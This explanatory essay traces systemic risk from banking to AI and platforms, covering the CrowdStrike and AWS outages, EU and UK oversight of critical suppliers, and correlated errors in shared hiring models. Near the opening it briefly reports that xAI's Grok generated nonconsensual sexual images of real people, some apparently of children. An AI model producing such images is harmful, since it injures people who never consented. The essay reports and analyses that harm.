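# Systemic risk from private platform and AI providers, and how it becomes a public regulatory concern

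## What makes a private company's failure a systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure or decision spreads through a system many people depend on and damages the system as well as the party that failed. The term comes from banking, where it became common in the 1980s and 1990s for the danger that trouble at one bank brings down others. The European Union has since used it in two laws on digital technology, one for the largest online platforms (2022) and one that covers the most capable AI models (2024). The companies concerned are private, but their failures can harm many people who are not their customers.

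Around the start of 2026, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, was producing large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Some of the images appeared to show children. People could be depicted even if they had never opened an X account or agreed to anything. The company had chosen what the chatbot would draw and where the images would appear, but the harm fell on people who had no part in those choices. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats the case as a near-perfect example of systemic risk in its newer sense. In its older sense, the term covers events such as bank runs.

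### How a banking system breaks

*What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its individual parts. Systemic risk is evident when the parts move together, such as when banks fail in clusters or the prices of many securities drop at once.

Kaufman, an economist, and Scott, a law professor, found that people used "systemic risk" for quite different processes. Some meant a shock so large that it hits nearly everybody, without specifying how the damage spreads. Others meant a chain reaction. Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B. If the loss is larger than B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), B fails too and defaults on Bank C. One bank with enough capital to absorb its loss can end the chain. A third process can occur even if the banks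 owe each other nothing. One bank fails from a cause that others may share, and depositors withdraw their money from every similar-looking bank until they can tell which ones are sound.

Systemic risk is often pictured as a chain reaction, in which one firm's failure causes others to fail, but the evidence for this is thin. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, it was the seventh-largest bank in the United States, and nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected them all. Congressional staff later calculated that if Continental's creditors had lost 60 percent of their money, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital, while a 10 percent loss would have done this to none. The economist Craig Furfine, whose work Kaufman and Scott cite, ran a similar exercise on American interbank lending in early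 1998. At a loss rate of 40 percent, the failure of the largest borrower would have caused two to six other banks to fail, which together held less than 1 percent of bank assets.

Kaufman and Scott conclude that trouble at one American bank spreads almost exclusively to banks exposed to the same or similar risks. Their evidence ends well before the 2008 crisis, and economists also dispute the older record. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) cites one researcher who attributed between a third and a half of the bank failures of the early 1930s to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and two others who blamed the banks' own weaknesses.

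Schwarcz, also a law professor, defines systemic risk as the risk that a shock will set off a chain of failures or heavy losses, making capital scarcer or more expensive for everyone who needs it. On this view, a firm's legal form matters little. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund and took no deposits, but the size of its exposure to other firms made it dangerous. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its bonds, prices moved against the fund, and it lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Federal Reserve feared that the fund's trading partners would all rush to close their positions at once and that some credit markets would stop working for days, so it brokered a settlement of the debts.

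European law uses a similar definition. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the working of the internal market. Under the definition's 2019 wording, any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree".

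### Why a bank's failure stopped being its own affair

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the contracts of the company that caused it. Schwarcz argues that systemic risk is an externality that takes the form of a tragedy of the commons. Each firm keeps the profit from taking an extra risk, while the cost of a collapse spreads to everyone, including people who lose their jobs but never traded in financial markets. Each firm has a reason to protect itself but not the others. He thinks an agreement among the firms would not solve the problem, because so much of the damage falls outside the industry.

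Governments tend to pay to prevent a collapse they see coming. When Continental Illinois was failing, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, protected every creditor in full, including those owed far more than the insurance limit of $100,000. Firms in that position came to be called "too big to fail". But a rescue gives people less reason to avoid risks in the future, because they expect others to save them from the consequences. This effect is known as moral hazard. *Does Bank Regulation Retard or Contribute to Systemic Risk?* argues that guarantees change the incentives of both bank managers and depositors, and can lead to more failures and larger losses. Schwarcz gives the example of American savings and loan associations that were already insolvent, stayed open with the backing of deposit insurance, and ran up $150 billion in losses.

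If Kaufman and Scott are right about Continental, the public's large guarantee prevented little damage. But officials couldn't be sure of that at the time, and the firms knew it. The state therefore claimed a right to supervise the banks it had backed and required them to hold minimum capital.

Supervision of this kind needs a way to identify systemically important firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office to collect data on systemic risk and a council to act on it, as the Manhattan Institute's skeptical *A Focus on 'Systemic Risk' Is Unlikely to End Well* recounts. The council can designate a nonbank financial company, which places it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designation in this sense, a public authority's formal decision that a named company is important enough to carry extra duties, later became a standard tool of digital law.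 Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, wants a clear measure of systemic risk in order to limit bailouts. If a firm's failure does not meet the definition, the government has no grounds to bail it out.

### From banks to platforms and AI models

Platforms and AI models have no depositors or capital ratios, so Hacker and colleagues, three scholars of AI and its regulation, used definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to derive four criteria that do not depend on money: the scale of the harm, its collective nature, whether anyone can reverse it, and the complexity of the connections along which it spreads.

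False statements by chatbots show how the criteria work. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This was grave for him, but Hacker and colleagues would not count the risk as systemic as long as such cases remain exceptional. They argue that it becomes systemic when plausible falsehoods reach people on a large scale and people stop trusting their sources of information, including evidence in court. This loss of trust is a collective harm that adding up individual injuries does not capture. People can correct a single falsehood, but the accumulated damage is hard to undo. The errors also spread to other companies' products built on the same model, by routes that nobody can fully predict.

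The criteria have no thresholds, which is a weakness. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination at scale, chatbot falsehoods and environmental damage, and all three of these broad problems qualify. The criteria exclude isolated errors, but it is less clear which large and lasting social harms they would exclude.

They also sort the risk by where it arises. At the level of one model, hundreds of products depend on the same system. If a leading language model is biased, the bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The danger is correlated failure, in which many users fail in the same way at the same time because they rely on the same supplier, model or data. It differs from ordinary unreliability because the alternatives fail too. Suppose each of a hundred hospitals loses its booking system on one day in a hundred. If the systems are separate and their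 faults unrelated, about one hospital is down on an average day, and its neighbours can take the patients. If all hundred share one system, they all go down together on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

Buying AI models from different suppliers may reduce risk less than expected, because models trained on similar data or built to similar designs can share faults. If banks trade on the advice of such models, they may all sell at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes this risk mathematically for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. For each type of harm *j*, each agent *k* has a reach ϱ<sub>kj</sub>, the most harm it can do, and a containment capacity γ<sub>kj</sub>, the harm that the controls around it can prevent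 or reverse. Both are in the same units, and containment counts only if it can act before the harm is done. When many agents depend strongly on common factors, they create a risk that adding more agents does not dilute. Schwarcz notes that investors likewise cannot diversify away a risk that moves with the market as a whole.

Grok on X is an example of a model inside a platform. Grok generates images, which X distributes to its users. Where a platform's recommendation software promotes whatever holds attention, it can spread harmful output to millions of people whom the model alone would never have reached. Predictive policing is an example of a model inside an institution. The software learns from past police records where to send patrols, so bias in those records carries over into current policy. More patrols then record more offences in the same districts, and those records are used in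 the next forecast.

In these last two examples, the software may be working as its makers intended, whereas the financial definitions begin with some kind of shock. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, distinguishes between risks that come *from* a technical system and risks *to* a social system such as public debate. He reads the European laws as covering both, and compares platforms and AI models to infrastructure. Control of infrastructure gives a private owner power beyond the market, including political power. Such an owner can therefore deliberately cause the kind of damage that would result from an accident in banking.

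In practice, the systemic risk depends on how few companies supply the underlying technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing, a handful of developers train the leading AI models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. Dozens of AI products that look like separate competitors to a customer may therefore depend on the same few suppliers.

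### Why a provider's own interest falls short

A provider (the company that develops or runs the platform, cloud service or model) loses money when it fails, because customers leave and some demand refunds. But this loss can be a small part of the total. Suppose an outage would cost the provider $10 million in refunds and lost business, and everyone else $500 million. A safeguard that is certain to prevent it costs $50 million. The safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole, but it would leave the provider $40 million worse off, which a manager would struggle to justify to shareholders.

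Better information does not solve this problem. *Identifying and Managing Systemic Risk* argues that even if financial disclosure helps firms fully understand a systemic risk, they will act to protect themselves but may still go ahead with a profitable deal that endangers the system. Schwarcz adds that people discount disasters because they are rare, so a firm may neglect even the harm it would suffer itself.

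The best evidence that private caution can limit the damage comes from the banks that dealt with Continental Illinois. The congressional staff found few at risk of failing, largely because the banks had kept their exposures small relative to their capital and had watched their positions. But these banks knew they had money at Continental and could take it elsewhere. A firm that buys software may not know whose cloud or model it depends on, and a backup system, its nearest equivalent to capital, is expensive to keep idle. The people in Grok's images could not protect themselves by limiting their positions, because they had none.

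That supports having public rules in general, but it doesn't show that any given rule is worth having. Schwarcz lists drawbacks of regulation, including the expense of enforcement and compliance, barriers to innovation, and the moral hazard that comes with any public promise of rescue.

### What finance has and digital law lacks

Several legal scholars doubt that the term "systemic risk" should have been extended beyond finance. In finance, a European Union regulation requires the European Systemic Risk Board to help prevent or reduce systemic risks to financial stability. The board develops a "risk dashboard" of indicators with the supervisory authorities to measure these risks, and issues warnings and recommendations. Palumbo finds no comparable unified theory of systemic risk for society as a whole. The digital laws protect such things as civic discourse and public security, which are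 politically contested and have no agreed measure. The companies themselves must work out what these values require, under the European Commission's supervision. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* warns that, without objective criteria, the resulting decisions may be arbitrary.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives a more basic reason for doubt, which is that each systemic risk is specific to its domain. Financial collapses and pandemics spread through different structures of connections, so there is no reason to assume that a measure designed for banks will fit other domains. The mathematical framework for AI agents described above instead assumes that one approach can work across domains, with each user specifying the type of harm.

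Even in finance, *Systemic Risks and Macroprudential Bank Regulation* reports no widespread agreement on how to define systemic risk, and it concludes that the American council created in 2010 had to act without a consensus on how to measure it. A writer in the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls Kaufman and Scott's definition probably the best so far, but questions what counts as a "breakdown" under it and whether the run on the British bank Northern Rock put the financial system at risk of one. As Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan remarked that what one observer calls a market failure another may consider a natural and healthy, if harsh, outcome.

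Systemic risks differ in how easily they can be measured, depending on what is at risk. Damage to civic discourse has no unit, but it is possible to count the hours a payment system is down or the employers who screen applicants with the same model. The provider usually holds the data needed to do so.

### The accountability gap

The accountability gap is the distance between the party whose decision creates a risk and the parties able to see it, order a change or obtain payment for the harm. Five questions bring it out in any particular case:

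- **Who decided?** The company or official whose choice created the risk.
- **Who bore the loss?** The people whom the harm reached, with or without a contract.
- **Who knew?** Those who could see the risk, and how early they could see it.
- **Who could order a change?** Those with legal power to make the company act, as distinct from power to advise or complain.
- **Who paid?** Those who in the end met the cost, who are often not the people who caused it.

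The two American rescues differed in how closely the firms had been supervised and in what public authorities did when they got into trouble. Managers made the decisions at both firms. At Continental Illinois, supervisors could inspect the books and order changes, and the deposit insurer covered losses that creditors would otherwise have borne. No authority supervised Long-Term Capital Management as a bank, and hedge funds disclosed so little that outsiders could hardly tell how much the fund had at stake, or with whom. When it came close to default, the Federal Reserve brokered a deal. Most technology companies started out in a position much closer to the hedge fund's than to the bank's.

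## Two technology outages and the supervision of critical suppliers

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed millions of computers. Its customers then included nearly 60 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue (Fortune, 2024), yet nobody supervised it the way American authorities had supervised Continental Illinois. Fifteen months later, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, disrupted thousands of companies for most of a day. Both outages began with a routine update rather than an attack.

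### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each customer machine to watch for signs of an attack. On Windows, the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early so that malicious software cannot start first. If an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but a fault in the sensor's kernel code stops the whole machine.

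CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program, which go through Microsoft's certification tests, and by sending out small "channel files" several times a day with rules for recognising the latest attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the program and the rules. A version released in February 2024 introduced a type of rule with 21 fields to compare against activity on the machine, but the program supplied data for only 20. For months the error did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's tests used the same setting, so they missed it. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a particular value in that field. When the sensor looked for the missing 21st item, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

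CrowdStrike had another program for checking files before release, but it was also written for 21 inputs and passed the file. CrowdStrike also did not try the file on a small group of machines first, a precaution called a staged rollout. Microsoft's certification could not have caught the problem, because it tests the sensor with the channel files that exist at the time of certification.

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). Repairs took far longer because many machines crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, and technicians had to remove the faulty one by hand. About 99 percent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

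Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because many of the devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded planes, and hospitals, banks and railways lost systems. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* notes that at least one 911 emergency line did too.

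A common estimate of the cost, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their outages. According to its *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), Parametrix drew on its monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses and its records of past failures, found that the outage had disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, and used its own model to estimate their direct losses by sector. The estimate excludes Microsoft. It also excludes knock-on losses at companies outside the Fortune 500, so the full cost was probably higher.

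Healthcare companies in the Fortune 500 lost the most, about $1.9 billion, followed by banks at $1.1 billion, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). The six airlines in the Fortune 500 together lost about $860 million. Parametrix published these figures only five days after the outage. Delta Air Lines, which canceled 7,000 flights, put its own loss at $500 million, more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines. Parametrix's figure may have been too low, Delta may have done unusually badly, or Delta's number may be high because it was preparing to sue.

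### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a cluster of data centres. The largest region, in Northern Virginia, also runs functions that customers in other regions need, such as checking logins. Many companies use DynamoDB, an AWS database, and AWS has built other services on it. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines.

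AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how those addresses disappeared. One program regularly produces a plan, a list of the addresses in use. Three copies of a second program apply the plans, each in a separate location so that the others can continue if one fails. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. The faster copy, which was cleaning up outdated plans, then deleted the old plan that had just come into use, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

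Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS had added the extra copies to make the system more reliable, but two of them interfered with each other and caused the outage. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began, but by then it had disrupted EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. Virtual servers that were already running carried on, but customers could not start new ones. When DynamoDB returned, the tracking system had to re-register so many machines that registrations expired before it could finish, and the work piled up. AWS had no established procedure for this recovery. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted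 parts of the system. Delays in sending network settings to new servers then caused automatic health checks to take working equipment out of service. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began.

For nearly the first three hours, customers couldn't open a support case with AWS to report what was happening to them.

The outage affected 142 AWS services, and people reported problems with more than 2,500 companies, according to McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025). Students could not submit work on the learning platform Canvas, and users of the payment app Venmo could not send money. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) put American companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million. That is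 about a tenth of its CrowdStrike estimate, even though the CrowdStrike figure covered only the Fortune 500. The most severe phase of the AWS outage came at night in the United States, and AWS could fix its own systems centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair machines spread across airports and hospitals.

### What the contracts paid

After a cloud outage, a customer's usual remedy is a service credit, a reduction in a later bill. In its standard terms for DynamoDB in a single region, AWS promises 99.99 percent availability over a month. If availability falls below that but stays at or above 99 percent, the customer can claim a credit worth 10 percent of its DynamoDB charges for the month.

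An imaginary online shop pays $20,000 a month for DynamoDB and normally makes a gross profit of $15,000 an hour. It could not reach its database from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m., or 172 minutes. October has 44,640 minutes, so if nothing else went wrong that month, availability was about 99.6 percent. The shop's credit is therefore 10 percent of $20,000, or $2,000. Its lost profit is 172/60 × $15,000, or $43,000, so the credit covers less than 5 percent of the loss.

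The shop might get nothing for the hours that followed. AWS's equivalent terms for EC2 depend on whether a customer's running servers can connect to the outside world. A company that could not start new servers that morning may have lost sales without meeting that test.

Suppliers also cap their liability, which limits what a customer can recover by suing. CrowdStrike's standard terms set the cap at the fees the customer has paid, so a customer can expect at most a refund, a lawyer told Business Insider. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that smaller firms have little power to do so with a dominant provider.

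Even Delta, one of the world's largest airlines, had signed a contract that capped CrowdStrike's liability and excluded consequential damages, which can include revenue lost because a product failed. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is less than 2 percent of the $500 million Delta claimed to have lost.

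Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. Its claim of gross negligence, or extreme carelessness, matters most for the liability cap, because Georgia courts generally will not let a contract excuse it. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove the claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The root cause analysis gives Delta some evidence, since CrowdStrike had neither tested the 21st field properly nor staged the release. CrowdStrike argues in its countersuit, quoted by ASIS International, that other large airlines were almost back to normal the next day while Delta struggled for days. If so, part of the loss came from how Delta ran its own systems. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending in April 2026.

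CrowdStrike did pay something outside court. In August 2024 it offered customers about $60 million in credits to encourage them to stay, roughly 1 percent of Parametrix's loss estimate for the Fortune 500 alone. It has also offered settlements to certain customers. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* calls these "immaterial," and the company expects insurance to cover them in full. Its own legal, professional and other expenses from the incident came to about $196 million by the end of April 2026, more than three times the credits. Some customers may have recovered more than these figures suggest. In 2026, United Airlines' cyber insurer refused to cover the airline's losses, saying third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

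The case for liability caps is reasonable. CrowdStrike's revenue in the year before the outage was about $3.1 billion, so paying the Fortune 500's estimated losses alone could have bankrupted it and left its customers without their security supplier. Unlimited liability would also raise prices for everyone. But a cap shifts losses to customers without giving them any power to inspect the supplier's testing.

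Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, but the outage disrupted the journeys of 1.4 million of them, according to 2LT International News. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence, and in June 2025 a federal court dismissed the case because a 1978 law deregulating airlines bars state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is a software company. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Passengers can still pursue some claims against Delta itself. The US Department of Transportation also investigated Delta's handling of the disruption and closed the case in 2026, as iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported. The remaining passenger claims and the department's investigation therefore concerned Delta, although CrowdStrike had supplied the faulty file.

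### Are large suppliers still the safer choice?

Defenders of the large cloud providers argue that cloud services are more reliable than the server rooms they replaced. An application that was down for the whole AWS outage but had no other failures would still have been available for 99.8 percent of the year. Many companies could not match that with their own equipment and staff. Parametrix also found that companies with cloud-based systems recovered from the CrowdStrike crash sooner than those that relied on physical computers.

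A single company has good reason to use a large cloud, but the risk of correlated failure remains. Customers who looked for an alternative on 20 October often found that it was down too.

A company can reduce its exposure by keeping a copy of its data in a second AWS region. Customers who had done this with DynamoDB could still reach the copies. The protection was incomplete because some login functions elsewhere depended on Virginia, as did certain queries in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, in every region.

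Using a second supplier protects against more kinds of failure. Actuarial Review describes a widespread outage of Microsoft's cloud on 29 October 2025, after a mistaken configuration change. A company able to switch between Microsoft and AWS could have kept running through both companies' outages. But it would have had to build its software to run on either cloud, keep two copies of its data synchronized, and pay for capacity that sat idle most of the time. If that cost the imaginary shop $5,000 a month, it would spend $60,000 a year to avoid a $43,000 loss, assuming one such outage a year. For a payment system that thousands of shops depend on, a second supplier might be worth the cost.

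A second cloud would not have protected a company from the CrowdStrike crash if its Windows machines ran the same sensor in both. A staged rollout was the cheaper remedy, and CrowdStrike introduced one within three weeks, along with more control for customers over when they receive new rules. After its own outage, AWS turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned new tests of how its server-tracking system recovers. Only the suppliers could make these changes, and few customers could have known to ask for them. This is the best argument for supervising suppliers directly instead of telling every customer to buy a backup service.

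### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers the technology risks of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Most of its duties fall on these firms, which must keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents and plan how to leave a supplier of critical functions. They must also consider the risk of depending too heavily on one cloud provider, though the act does not require them to use two.

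It also allows the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, to designate a technology supplier as a critical third party and oversee it directly. They apply four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms that use it;
- how important those firms are to the financial system;
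- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or move data elsewhere.

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, 29 days after the AWS outage. It names 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The others include software companies such as SAP and Oracle, the data provider Bloomberg, the telecoms groups Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and several consultancies and data-centre operators.

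The authorities left out CrowdStrike. They have not published their reasons for excluding particular companies, but the fourth criterion, how easily a supplier can be replaced, may be part of the explanation. A bank can replace its security software over some months, which makes the supplier look less critical, but that would not have helped the bank during the outage on the morning of 19 July.

The lead overseer of each designated supplier is whichever of the three authorities supervises the largest share of the supplier's financial customers, measured by assets. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, for example to security, contract terms or subcontracting. The supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If it does not reply, or gives a poor explanation, the overseer can say so publicly.

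The overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months, if the supplier withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on what it has done. It cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. The strongest sanction, available as a last resort, is for national supervisors to require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would be hard to carry out against a supplier like AWS, because the banks would need an alternative.

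An inspector under this kind of oversight would probably not have found the race condition behind the AWS outage, which AWS's own engineers had missed. But the inspector could have asked whether AWS had a tested procedure for restarting its server-tracking system after a large failure. AWS had no such procedure, and customers could not reliably start new servers for much of the following day.

### The UK's critical third parties regime

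In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical, after consulting the financial regulators, if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise the supplier's services to financial firms. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

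Under the British rules, a designated supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its important services, manage the risks they bring, and test whether it can keep those services running in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also control how it makes changes to its systems. Weak control over such changes caused the CrowdStrike crash. The supplier must report serious incidents to both the regulators and the affected financial firms. The EU act puts the reporting duty on the financial firms, which may know only that a service has stopped working.

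British regulators have the stronger formal powers. They can direct a supplier to take or stop a particular action. They cannot fine it, but they can publicly censure it and restrict the services it provides to financial firms.

These powers apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. When the AWS outage disrupted British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax, the rules had been in force for almost ten months but did not apply to AWS. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Treasury had still not designated any company and urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

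### Banks that rely on the same AI models

None of the 19 companies on the EU's November 2025 list is mainly an AI developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, but some of them sell access to AI models. Google sells access to its own models through its designated cloud business, while Microsoft and AWS sell access to other developers' models as well as their own. The EU act defines technology services broadly enough to cover a model that a bank uses over the internet, so the authorities could designate an AI developer directly if enough financial firms came to depend on it.

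In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, described two dangers from AI. The first is that one of the few AI suppliers many firms rely on could stop working, in a failure resembling the AWS outage. The second can occur while everything is running normally. A flaw in a model that many banks use to judge borrowers could lead them all to underestimate the same risk, and traders with similar models could all sell at once.

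The supply of AI models was already somewhat concentrated. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, the three most common outside suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 percent of all the suppliers that firms named, up from 18 percent two years earlier. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, warned in October 2025 that authorities lacked good data on how critical these suppliers were and how easily firms could replace them. Two months later, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board listed the use of similar models and supplier concentration among the ways AI could increase systemic risk.

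The EU and UK regimes are better suited to outages than to flawed models shared by many banks. A supervisor can ask a cloud company how often its service fails and how quickly it recovers. A flawed model can have a perfect record on both measures while leading many banks to lend too much to the same borrowers. To detect this, supervisors would have to compare decisions across banks. The Treasury Committee proposed a step towards this in January 2026, when it called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests.

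## Many employers, one screening model: errors that repeat everywhere

A lending model that many banks share can mislead all of them while it is running normally. Researchers have directly measured the same problem in hiring. Many large employers use software to score applicants before a person reads their applications, and they often buy it from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that by May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

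When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

### The arithmetic of repeated rejection

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model, they wrongly reject the same people, and one qualified applicant in ten gets no interview anywhere. If six share a model and the other four judge independently, the six count as a single decision, and the chance is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000.

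In all three cases, each employer makes the same number of mistakes, and the average applicant receives one wrongful rejection. So an employer that checks only its own error rate can't tell these cases apart.

Real errors are rarely identical or fully independent, but even a small overlap matters. Suppose 1 percent of qualified applicants have some feature, such as a long career break, that causes every employer's model to reject them. Then at least 1 percent of qualified applicants are rejected everywhere, even if all the other errors are independent. That is a hundred million times the rate for ten employers whose errors are all independent.

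### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Employers can also be worse off when they share a screening algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's recruiter, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

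The proof relies on two main conditions. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second on the same list. This makes a fresh opinion valuable to the firm that hires second. The second condition is that this firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better if both kept their recruiters.

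For example, suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A recruiter knows the right order half the time and otherwise guesses at random. The algorithm knows it 53 percent of the time and otherwise guesses too. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a recruiter** | $127,100 | $126,200 |
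| **Firm uses the algorithm** | $129,500 | $126,500 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both choose it, each is about $600 worse off than if both had used recruiters. The firm that hires second no longer has an independent opinion, and the small gain in accuracy does not make up for that. If the algorithm had the right order 55 percent of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it.

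The theorem therefore shows that a loss is possible, but it gives little reason to expect a large one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. These results concern the total value of the people hired, so they do not show whether the same people keep being rejected.

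### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran early experiments to test whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. They used records of 1,000 German credit contracts and a US census survey of 3.6 million people to train models for separate tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. They compared models trained on the same people's records with models each trained on different people from the same dataset.

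They then divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the errors were independent. For example, if two models each fail 10 percent of people, the expected share failed by both is 1 percent. If the actual share is 5 percent, the ratio is 5.

Sharing records generally raised this ratio, even though the models' overall error rates were almost the same in both versions. In the census data, the overlap was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it. Sharing a large pre-trained model had less predictable effects. In tests on celebrity photographs, errors overlapped less among models built on the same pre-trained model than among models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

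None of those tests involved hiring, and they came before employers began using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of these models. In one set of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

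The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of these people may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20 percent isn't a rate of wrongful rejection.

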